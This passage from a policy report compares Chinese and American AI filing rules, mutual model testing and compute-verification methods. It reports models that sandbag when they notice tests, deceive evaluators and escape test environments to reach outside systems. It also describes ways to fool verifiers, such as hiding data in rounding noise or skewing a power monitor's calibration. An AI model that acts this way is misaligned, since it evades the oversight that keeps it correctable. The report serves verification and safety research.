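The unfiltered account is the most useful item for anyone interested in frontier risks. It lets officials see the model's own answers, much as CAISI sometimes receives models with their safeguards removed. But most of the material on the list concerns content. Article 4 of the rules requires services to uphold "socialist core values" and forbids, among other things, material that incites subversion or separatism. The current national standard, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), has chapters on training data, model security and safety measures, and an annex on the main risks in training data and generated content.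 Officials could ask an unfiltered model for help with a pathogen, but the Guangzhou guide does not require this test.

Providers also had to pay close attention to long-term risks under an earlier set of requirements, which AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* reproduces in English. This duty is much looser than having to pass a test. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre under the CAC, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards.

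Apps that simply call a model already on file must register with the local CAC office but do not have to submit a security assessment report.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing and 955 apps or functions had completed local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These figures were up from 748 and 435 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) notes that the figures do not count models or companies. A foreign government could not use them to infer how many large training runs China had carried out.

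The published entries reveal little. Apple's Chinese subsidiary has one for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's phones. It lists the company, the model's name, its use and the filing date of 8 July 2026, according to ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026). The filing number contains the digits 20250616. If they are the application date, 16 June 2025, approval took more than a year.

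### One model from training to approval

Suppose a company in Shanghai uses rented chips to carry out the illustrative training run described earlier. The run starts on 1 January and finishes in the second week of April. The company's engineers then use the model internally, and in September the company decides to offer it to the public.

No CAC filing is due in January, but two voluntary schemes could still let Shanghai officials learn where a large amount of computing is taking place and who is paying for it. *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2025年度“模塑申城”工程服务商推荐目录申报工作的通知* (2025), a notice by the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, requires computing providers that want a place on a list recommended by the city to connect their data centres to Shanghai's energy-monitoring platform. The city also subsidises companies that rent computing power to develop models, and applicants would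 presumably have to document what they rented. Both schemes serve industrial policy and energy efficiency.

Suppose a company finishes training a model in April. It doesn't have to file anything then, or during the months it uses the model internally. In September it asks the Shanghai office of the CAC for the filing form. The state learns from the completed form who developed the model, how it works and what data went into it. Officials see some of what it can do during testing. Foreigners learn that the model exists when the CAC finally adds the service to its public list.

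The Guangzhou guide does not list training compute among the items to submit, though the form, which applicants get from their provincial office, could still have a field for it. Officials may also be able to estimate it. Article 19 of the 2023 rules lets them require a provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data. If they also know the number of parameters, they can estimate the training compute with the usual rule of thumb. The estimate would omit failed runs and experiments, but it would be enough to show that a model had passed a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

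The timing is a bigger problem. The reference agreement requires a declaration before training starts, but here the first compulsory contact comes eight months later. Even a rival that received the filing the same day would have lost the entire warning period.

Beijing does collect figures on computing power in other ways. A report by the state's internet information centre put the country's AI computing power at 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177 per cent in a year, according to UDN's *從「嘗鮮」漸變日常幫手 陸生成式AI用戶突破7億人* (2026). A national total cannot show which company used the machines or for what, but some official body is evidently compiling the figures. An agreement would need to connect them to what the CAC knows about models.

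### Models that never reach the Chinese public

The filing duties apply only to services available to the public in mainland China. Article 2 of the 2023 rules exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A laboratory would therefore not have to file even if it trained the largest model in the country and used it internally for a year to write code and design experiments.

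The same wording appears to leave out models that only the military uses and models that Chinese companies sell only abroad. The rules do not define "the public", and whether they cover sales to other businesses is disputed. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026) describes one view that a closed service for a few named corporate customers falls outside the rules, and another that a standard product on sale to any business counts as public.

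Open-weight models are another weak point. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that merely releasing the weights may not clearly count as providing a service. Anyone who builds a public product on the model in China may have to file it. But by then copies may be running in many countries, and the original developer can't withdraw them.

Zhao adds that once the rules apply, regulators can examine how the developer trained the underlying model, including its data, labelling and algorithms. The exemption therefore delays scrutiny of models that later go on sale in China and prevents scrutiny of models that never do. An American official would be most interested in the models that are never sold, such as a military system or a model that automates AI research inside a laboratory.

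Evasion is also a problem, at least among small products. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that in the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes an earlier campaign that specifically targeted unfiled models. A company using 35,000 chips would find it much harder to hide from its own government, so the more serious worry for Washington is a training run that the government knows about and leaves out of its declarations.

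### A framework that names the dangers

China's technical authorities have described the risks of unreleased models very directly. On 14 September 2026, TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, published the third version of its safety framework. The committee wrote it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the CAC, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

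TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people may be unable to predict or control how fast it advances. It says models may deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. It also cites reports that some models deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, and that others escaped an isolated test environment and entered real outside systems to raise their scores. American laboratories have similar concerns, and several have reported similar incidents.

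In its framework, TC260 says that developers of closed models design their safety mechanisms alone, and that outsiders have difficulty checking them. It also criticizes open-weight models because users can strip out the safeguards and developers cannot repair every copy. In talks on verification, Chinese negotiators could cite the first point to ask for access to closed American models, and American negotiators could cite the second to ask about open Chinese ones. TC260's list of risks also includes countries that use "export controls" to cut others off from chips and software. Dong complained that American safety language serves commercial interests, and an American reader could make a similar complaint about this entry.

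The framework does not require reporting. Zhao calls it guidance, and notes that it recommends that developers check safety during training but gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to stay inside a laboratory during those checks. It also grades risk partly by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it spreads. These criteria differ from training compute, so a Chinese negotiator working from the framework might propose a different threshold.

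This kind of guidance can later become policy. The Carnegie Endowment described the previous version, whose acknowledgments included Alibaba and Huawei, as the joint work of leading Chinese experts and thought it could serve as a basis for future rules. According to Merits & Tree, the state planning agency said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on a national AI law. If that law required companies to report deception or self-improvement in unreleased models, the state would learn much more than it does from the present filings.

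Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped write the framework, told CNR that China was combining companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. An international arrangement could use the same structure, with a joint American and Chinese team making some of the spot checks, though Li did not suggest letting foreigners take part.

### What American authorities receive

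The United States has no national filing procedure for AI models, but it came close to adopting one that would have suited the reference agreement better than any the CAC runs. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report each quarter any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they were carrying out or planned to start within six months. They would also have reported any cluster with a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ operations a second, and answered questions about their security, their ownership of model weights and the results of safety tests.

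The illustrative run, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, would have been just large enough to require reporting. The cluster would have been too small, because 35,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each reach only 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, about a third of the limit. The US government would still have learned about the run before it began. The proposed rule was based on an executive order by Joe Biden that Donald Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the department never put it into effect.

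State laws have filled part of the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

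That last duty covers the models that the Chinese rules exempt. But the summaries describe risks, and the law does not require developers to state how much compute they used, so an outsider can infer only that a company subject to the law has passed 10²⁶ operations. California also requires developers to report certain kinds of deception by a model against its own developer, which makes binding a small part of what the Chinese framework only recommends.

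New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's governor signed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree. None of these laws gives an advance list of training runs to the federal government, which would have to make the declarations to Beijing.

Chinese companies have less time to report serious incidents. Most network operators must report a serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial office of the CAC within four hours, according to Mondaq. The rule covers cybersecurity in general, so it would apply more clearly to an AI agent that broke into a network than to a model that deceived its developer in a laboratory. The incident channel promised in September could use both countries' reports if the two governments agreed on which incidents to share.

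### What the two systems have in common

The table compares what the rules require, using California and New York for the American side. It leaves out voluntary arrangements such as CAISI's testing agreements.

| Who collects it | Information | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Identity of a released frontier model | Filing before public launch | Public report on release |
| Both | Safety assessment | Full report to the regulator | Published summary from larger developers |
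| Both | Serious incidents | Four hours for serious cyber incidents | 72 hours in New York, usually 15 days in California |
| Mainly China | Training data and labelling rules | Yes | Only a public summary of the data, under another California law |
| Only China | Test accounts for officials | Yes | No |
| Only the US | Risks from models in internal use | No | Summaries to California |
| Neither, as far as the published rules show | Exact training compute | Not on the Guangzhou list | No |
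| Neither | Notice before a training run | No | Proposed in 2024, then dropped |
| Neither | Site and chips used for a run | No | No |

The overlap covers information about finished products and their failures. The reference agreement depends on the information in the bottom three rows, which both governments would have to start collecting. China could extend an existing duty by requiring companies to file whenever they plan a run above the threshold, whether or not they intend to launch a product. The United States could revive the 2024 proposal, but either the administration would have to accept the kind of reporting rule it abandoned, or Congress would have to pass one.

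China's filings are strong evidence that it can make companies disclose. Services from Baidu and DeepSeek were among the 346 on file by March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), and the list has more than tripled since. Foreign companies comply as well. Apple now asks developers in its Chinese app store for filing details and proof of a security assessment, and has given existing apps until 31 January 2027 to provide them, according to ITHome's *苹果中国区 App Store 开发者平台新增 AIGC 合规入口* (2026). Beijing would therefore struggle to argue that it cannot obtain a declaration from a Chinese laboratory.

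Article 19 requires officials who take part in assessments and inspections to protect state secrets, trade secrets and personal information, so the CAC would probably need new legal authority or the companies' consent to send parts of a filing to Washington. Even Chinese agencies may not share filings easily with each other, since the legal study *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* recommends creating a mechanism for them to do so. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that results from a separate testing programme at CAICT, a Chinese research institute, are also mostly anonymous, which suggests that the US government should not expect to be told which company's model failed.

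American officials could at least find out what the CAC asks filers. Apple's subsidiary has been through the procedure and could describe the form and the tests, unless Chinese law or the terms of the filing forbid it. Its description would show whether the form already has a field for compute, which greatly affects how much China would have to change.

Checking a shared filing would be harder. If the model is open-weight, an American engineer can download the weights and count the parameters, but must rely on the developer for the number of training tokens. If the model is closed, the engineer can check neither figure. Even accurate filings would omit models used only by the People's Liberation Army.

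## Testing each other's models

American testers can find out what most Chinese models can do without a filing or anyone's permission, because most leading Chinese developers publish their model weights. An American agency can download a model and examine it on its own computers. The strongest American models are closed, so anyone who wants to test one has to go through the developer, and the US government has barred foreigners from some of them. China therefore already provides much of what a testing agreement would require of it, while the United States provides very little.

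Chinese models may become harder for American agencies to obtain. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. Alibaba has since unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. If other developers do the same, American agencies will lose the free access they now have, and Washington will have more reason to offer something in return for access.

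### What American testers have found

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much a tester can do with a model's weights. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI downloaded it from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, ran it on its own cloud servers, and repeated two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly.

CAISI then put GLM-5.2 and its rivals on a common scale similar to chess ratings. A model's chance of completing a task depends on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty, and each 400-point increase in a model's rating multiplies its odds of success by ten. If one model completes a task half the time, a model rated 400 points lower completes it about 9 per cent of the time. GLM-5.2 matched an OpenAI model released six months earlier overall, and an Anthropic model released four months earlier on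 cyber tasks.

The gap was wider on a programming test that CAISI keeps private. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent, compared with 75 and 81 per cent on a well-known public test. The private test may be harder, or the public questions may have been in the models' training data. Keeping a test private protects its questions from being used in training, but it also prevents Z.ai from checking GLM-5.2's score.

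GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working *exploit*, code that attacks through a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

On 23 July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a further test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 a week earlier and was not yet due to publish the weights, so the testers presumably used a hosted version. They gave it 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser and measured how far it could exploit each one. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It never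 gained full control of a target, whereas the American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws.

The testers also asked Kimi K3 to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. One success in ten is weak evidence, since the true success rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 45 per cent. The network also had no active defenders.

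Other testers have reached different conclusions about the gap between the two countries. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI also found that the gap was growing, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index on which it had stayed about the same. In November, an Israeli security firm reported that DeepSeek and Z.ai models had found planted flaws in web applications at least as well as five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Finding flaws in a web application is a different task from turning a known browser flaw into an exploit, so both cyber results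 could be right.

### Chinese objections

Dong's complaint about standards that American institutions write for American products would also apply to CAISI's private tests. CAISI has also mixed political measurements with measurements of danger. Its November 2025 test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking included a "CCP alignment score" for how far the model repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points. The score may interest an American buyer, but a Chinese official could cite it as proof that the tests are not really about safety.

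In September, the Chinese journal *Wenhua Zongheng* published a translation of a report by the American think tank CNAS. The report recommends that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. In their introduction, the journal's editors make a broader accusation, describing such "security threats" as a means of lobbying the American state to suppress China. They were not writing about CAISI's results, but CAISI would be the obvious body to carry out the assessments.

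CAISI's recent treatment in Washington makes the center harder to defend. It published both July assessments after officials had reportedly told it to pause. By November it had stopped releasing research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It had no permanent leader, its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, and its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

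### What Chinese testers can reach

The CAICT safety tests that ChinAI describes were on Chinese models. A Chinese laboratory can test a publicly sold American model if it gets around the developer's regional restrictions, but unlike CAISI, it will be testing the model with all its safeguards on.

In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, as The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports. China has no authorised access to Mythos, so he probably relied on American descriptions of it or on intelligence.

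Anthropic announced in April that Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws, and shared the model with partners who could use it to strengthen their defences. The group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. A Chinese think tank had asked for access, but MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Since the request did not come from the Chinese government, the refusal is only weak evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a joint test that both governments supported.

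The US government then restricted access more than Anthropic had. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive cyber and biology questions. Three days later, the government sent the company an export control order restricting foreign access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from public use. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5, but only approved American users had access to the more capable Mythos 5.

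The partial reversal suggests that Washington can tolerate foreigners using a strong model with its safeguards on. Letting Chinese officials examine one with its safeguards off would be much harder. MacCarthy and Schonander quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive", even for defensive work.

### Four levels of access

The two countries could start by exchanging test methods. Each would explain how it chooses tasks, marks answers and decides that a result is dangerous. This would show whether the other side knows how to look for a risk, but it would not prove anything about a particular model. Bucknall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, which were simple enough to explain without revealing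 weapons secrets.

The main thing to protect is the test questions, because a developer that has seen them can train a model to pass. Scale AI built a chemistry test with CAISI, and a Scale executive gave this reason for withholding its data, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The two governments could share their methods and a few sample questions and keep the rest secret.

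At the next level, **each side runs agreed tests at home and shares the results**. A host would reveal its models' scores, and perhaps their weaknesses, but no one from the other country would have access to the models. The inspecting state would learn only what the host chose to report. If Moonshot had reported just one of Kimi K3's nine failed attacks on the simulated network, the report would have been accurate but badly misleading. To prevent such selective reporting, the parties would have to fix the number of attempts in advance and exchange complete logs.

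American testers could repeat a Chinese result if the model's weights were public, but Chinese testers could not repeat an American one, so China would be right to consider shared scores an unequal bargain. Washington would have its own doubts about how much Chinese developers disclose. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that researchers found published safety results for only 31 of 857 Chinese models, although the companies may have done other tests privately. The report gave no comparable figure for American developers. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* gives the example of Z.ai, which removed a public list of software flaws that its model had found and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

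**Queries through a supervised interface** would give China evidence about American models that it cannot get now. Chinese testers would put their own questions to a model while the developer's staff watched, either in a room in the United States or at a terminal that both governments control. The weights would stay on the developer's servers. Because the host would not know the questions beforehand, the answers would be much better evidence than a score it had reported itself. However, the host could still connect a different model from the one it claimed to be testing.

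The host would see every question, and so learn what the testers know and fear. The testers would leave with the model's answers, which could help train a Chinese model. That risk varies with the test. The chemistry test has 600 questions, so at 1,000 tokens an answer it would produce 600,000 tokens, far fewer than the billions that American agencies accuse Chinese companies of extracting. Ten attempts at the simulated network attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens each, could use a billion tokens, though much of that would be text the model read rather than wrote.

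**Tests on the weights inside a sealed facility** reveal the most. Testers could remove a model's learned refusals, train it further on dangerous tasks and study its internal workings. They would come closest to finding the worst harm someone could do with a stolen copy. American agencies already have this access to China's open-weight models without needing a sealed facility.

If a closed model were stolen even once, its developer would lose everything it was protecting. Even honest testers would learn about the model's design. The facility would have to contain the model as well as the people. Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at UK AISI, and Dong notes that the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. A model that attacked an outside network from a joint facility would cause the kind of incident that the two governments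 set up their new channel to discuss.

### What a test cannot rule out

Even a thorough test covers only one version of a model in one set-up. CAISI warns that Z.ai's online service might give different results from the copy CAISI downloaded, especially on safeguards. Small choices in how a test is run can also change the scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and its score on the browser exploits was 21 per cent in CAISI's first July assessment but 24 per cent in the one with UK AISI. Developers also replace models quickly, and by November Moonshot had moved on to Kimi K3.1 Pro. A certificate for an earlier model is of little use unless someone can show which model is running now.

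A model may also recognise a test and hold back, as China's safety framework warns, so a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found more generally that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Testers with the weights can train the model briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps, which would suggest that it had been underperforming. Testers who can only use the model through an interface can only disguise the test as ordinary work and compare the results.

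A developer or government could train a model to underperform on purpose. This is the more worrying case for an agreement between rivals, because the host would know which questions trigger the behaviour and could keep them out of the agreed tests.

The most capable model may never reach the testers. A company can use a new model internally for months before release, and neither government has to tell the other that it exists. With testing alone, each government would examine only the models the other chose to present. Under the reference agreement, if a developer declared a large training run, the other side could ask to test the resulting model and would notice if it were missing.

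### Which risks to start with

Both governments would lose if a terrorist group used a model to make a pathogen or a nuclear device. Asia Society thinks biological and nuclear weapons may be the most workable early topic for technical exchange, because neither country wants the knowledge to spread. Cyber is more sensitive, since each government accuses the other of hacking and uses some of the same skills itself. Washington has classified its new cyber benchmark for frontier models partly because the thresholds could reveal what American agencies can do.

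Biological and nuclear tests themselves contain secrets, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. A question that checks whether a model understands warhead design reveals something about warhead design. CAISI's biology test suggests a way to reduce this problem. It measures how often a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct, so graders do not need the correct recipe.

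That kind of test favours American companies, however. A closed model's refusals protect the public as long as the developer controls access. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so for most Chinese models, knowledge matters more than refusals. The parties would have to test both, and keep much tighter control of the questions that test knowledge.

Some cyber tests could still be suitable. The browser test is public, so both countries can read it, and it uses flaws that the developers have already fixed. Tests of whether an agent stays inside its permitted environment would also reveal few weapons secrets, and a senior Chinese internet regulator said in September that such escapes needed particular vigilance. China's priorities may be broader, since the state-led safety benchmark described in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model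 risks* (Chen, 2026) also covers data leaks and false answers.

A first joint test should use open-weight models from both countries, so that neither side has to reveal secrets. A team from each country would run the same biology questions separately, and the teams would compare scores before seeing each other's logs. With 600 questions, their scores could differ by up to about six percentage points by chance alone. A larger difference would mean that they were not really running the same test, and they would have to find out why before trusting any score from a closed model.

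The two countries should also test whether they can detect a model that has been trained to hide its abilities. Engineers from both countries could prepare several copies of one model and secretly train some of them to fail questions that test for dangerous abilities. If both teams identified the altered copies, the United States would have a reason to let Chinese testers question a closed American model with its safeguards on, and China would have a reason to take the answers seriously. If the altered copies passed as harmless, neither government should accept a low score from the other as evidence that a model is safe.

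## Checking what chips are doing without seeing the work

Testing a model does not show which model a data centre is running. Suppose an American operator declares that the 200,000 chips in a data centre are used only to serve an approved model to customers. To check this, China would need evidence about billions of computations, but the operator would refuse to show China the weights or even one customer's question. The reference agreement raises a similar problem, because an operator that declares no training run is in effect claiming that its chips were doing something else.

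Engineers have proposed several ways to test such claims without the data leaving the building. Some of the equipment is already on the market, and some has worked only in small experiments or in theory.

### Recording traffic and re-running samples

The main design relies on *hashes*. A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, but in practice nobody can recover the data from the hash or find different data with the same hash. An operator can therefore hand over a hash without revealing the data, and if it later changes the data, the new version won't match the hash.

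*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes the recording equipment, and one researcher's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, adds the later steps. Put together, the process would look like this:

1. **Recording.** Devices called *network taps* sit on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. They calculate hashes of the passing traffic and send only the hashes to the inspecting state. A glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator an identical copy of the signal, so it can check that nothing else is leaving.
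2. **The log.** The operator keeps the original traffic and writes a log of what each group of hashes represents, such as one customer's question and the approved model's answer.
3. **The challenge.** The inspecting state picks hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching data into a sealed cluster in its own building. If the data is missing or gives a different hash, the operator has failed the check.
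4. **The re-run.** The sealed cluster puts the same question to the approved model and compares the result with the recorded answer. The operator would have handed over a hash of the model's weights when the model was approved, so it could not quietly load another one.
5. **The verdict.** Only a short result in an agreed format leaves the cluster, for example a list of the hashes that passed.

Both governments can rely on the sealed cluster because each supplies some of its computers, and no result leaves until the computers agree.

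### The arithmetic of sampling

The inspecting state does not have to re-run everything. If a share *f* of the records is false and it draws *n* records at random, its chance of drawing at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* gives the case in which one record in 1,000 is false and the inspecting state draws 3,200:

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

As when inspectors open servers to check a chip count, a very large site needs no more samples than a small one.

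But *f* can be tiny for a hidden training run, because the training happens inside the cluster and only the finished model has to leave. The trillion-parameter model from the earlier example takes up two terabytes. By the paper's figures, 200,000 chips working at full capacity would send customers about 80 gigabytes a second, or nearly 700,000 terabytes in 100 days. Two undeclared terabytes would be about three parts in a million of that traffic, and the inspecting state would need roughly a million samples for a 95 per cent chance of finding them. Under the working draft, software would screen millions of workloads a day, so a million samples may be practical, but a few hundred spot checks would almost certainly miss the model.

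Instead of sending the model out, the operator could use it inside the cluster, perhaps for AI research, and send out only short results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* acknowledges that its taps make it harder to remove the results of hidden work but do not directly prevent the work. To detect the work, inspectors would need taps on the links between chips, or a way to account for how the chips spend their time.

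### When an honest answer does not repeat

Checking a computation by re-running it also requires the second run to give the same answer, which AI chips do not guarantee. They round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits and occasionally a word of the answer. If the inspecting state tolerates small differences, a dishonest operator can hide information in them.

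*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. At 2,000 tokens a second on each of 200,000 chips, that adds up to 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out the two-terabyte model in under five days, disguised as ordinary customer answers. This is a worst case in which the operator controls every answer. By comparison, an operator that faked hardware failures to send coded signals could send only about 1,000 bits a day.

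The remedy is to make the re-run exact. The operator would record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests each chip handled at once. According to the working draft, only the number of simultaneous requests changes from moment to moment when a model is serving customers. This claim rests partly on the draft author's own experiments, so other engineers should repeat them on a large commercial service before negotiators rely on the claim.

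Even an exact system would sometimes report a mismatch because of a software fault or a cosmic ray. If one honest record in a million failed and the inspecting state checked a million a day, it would get about one false alarm a day. The working draft says the two sides need an agreed procedure for telling faults from cheating, but does not supply one.

A *zero-knowledge proof* would remove the need for a sealed cluster. The operator would prove mathematically that an answer came from the approved model, without showing anyone the model. These proofs are slow. The working draft cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. Three hundred such proofs would take one chip a tolerable three days or slightly less, but a million would take 25 years. Frontier models are also much larger, and reproducing a chip's rounding inside a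 proof is still an open problem.

### Attestation by the chip

A chip can also produce the evidence itself through *attestation*, in which it uses a secret key stored in its circuits to sign a statement about what it is or what software it has loaded. The inspecting state checks the signature against a public key from the manufacturer. In the example data centre, the chips would sign statements that they had loaded the approved model and the agreed software. The weights would stay in a protected area that even the operator's other programs could not read.

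In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think attestation by features built into chips could in time leave the smallest margin of error of any method. But a chip's signature on a statement only proves that the signer had the key. A manufacturer that kept a copy could forge statements for its government, and an attacker who extracted the key from a chip could forge them too. Operators might also have to replace chips whose security was too weak.

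*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls Nvidia's H100 the most relevant existing product because its protected area is on the AI chip itself, but says that using it for verification still needs research and development. It cites earlier work that found that the H100 did not support protected workloads spread over several AI chips, a feature Nvidia had suggested it would add in its next generation. Frontier models run on many chips at once, so an agreement would need that feature to be reliable.

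### Power

Electricity use can reveal hidden work even when no data is sent out. Suppose each of the 200,000 chips draws 1.5 kilowatts, or 300 megawatts in all. If the sealed cluster's re-runs show that the declared work should need only 250 megawatts, the operator has to explain the other 50. An estimate accurate to within 5 per cent could still miss 10,000 hidden chips. Those chips would need 350 days for the illustrative training run, which 35,000 chips could finish in 100.

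Finer measurements can show what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He gave his software only recordings of idle periods and inference (running a finished model) to learn from, and had it flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training he had disguised in five ways. In a separate test, he alternated short bursts of training with inference, and the software caught all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds.

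Those results are impressive for a sensor with no access to the data, and they improve on two earlier studies from 2026 that Kimpson describes. The software in those studies learned from labelled examples of training and was correct about 97 or 98 per cent of the time, but in one study detection fell to 43 per cent for a disguise the software had not seen. Kimpson did not test that disguise.

The monitor's main weakness is its calibration recording of honest work. Kimpson found that an operator who slipped about 90 seconds of training into a 28-minute recording could make the monitor miss one kind of hidden training. The monitor also raised fewer false alarms than before, so inspectors would have had no warning. They would have to supervise the recording and regularly run known training to check that the monitor detects it.

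The experiment was also very small. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, and the only declared work was idling and running inference on that model. A commercial operator would have to record every kind of work it does, because the monitor treats anything unfamiliar, including ordinary scientific computing, as a possible violation. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is too few to measure a rate, but if the same rate held for 35,000 separately monitored chips, inspectors would receive about 95,000 false alarms a day. They would probably need to combine signals from many chips before investigating.

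### Proof of erased memory

Inspectors may also want to check that a cluster's memory holds no other model. They can fill the memory with random data that the operator cannot predict or compress, then request randomly chosen pieces of it under a strict time limit. A machine that returns every piece in time has no room left for a hidden model. The operator then loads the approved model. Overwriting the memory would also erase the progress of a secret training run, unless the operator had saved a copy elsewhere.

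The time limit is the weak point, because AI chips share very fast connections and a cheating operator could store the random data on a neighbouring server and fetch it in time. Inspectors can prevent this by disconnecting the servers or placing a timing device very close to the memory. According to the working draft *A system overview*, wiping the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their solid-state drives would take hours. An operator might accept this once a month but not every day.

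This is the least mature of the methods. The draft's author knows of no demonstration in which a device on the network distinguished one AI server's memory from the next server's, and describes the experiments at the hardware company Amodo as early-stage.

### Two studies from July 2025

Two large studies published in the same month tried to assess what these methods could achieve together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative rated several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them immediately and after five years of serious effort.

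| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or sharing chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Perhaps |
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

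The reference agreement belongs in the fourth row. The study finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, but most of those agreements do not require anyone to find out what a chip is computing. For data centres, it recommends installing simple monitoring devices at each site and building a data centre that both sides have checked, where they could analyse secret data.

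The study rests on four pessimistic assumptions:

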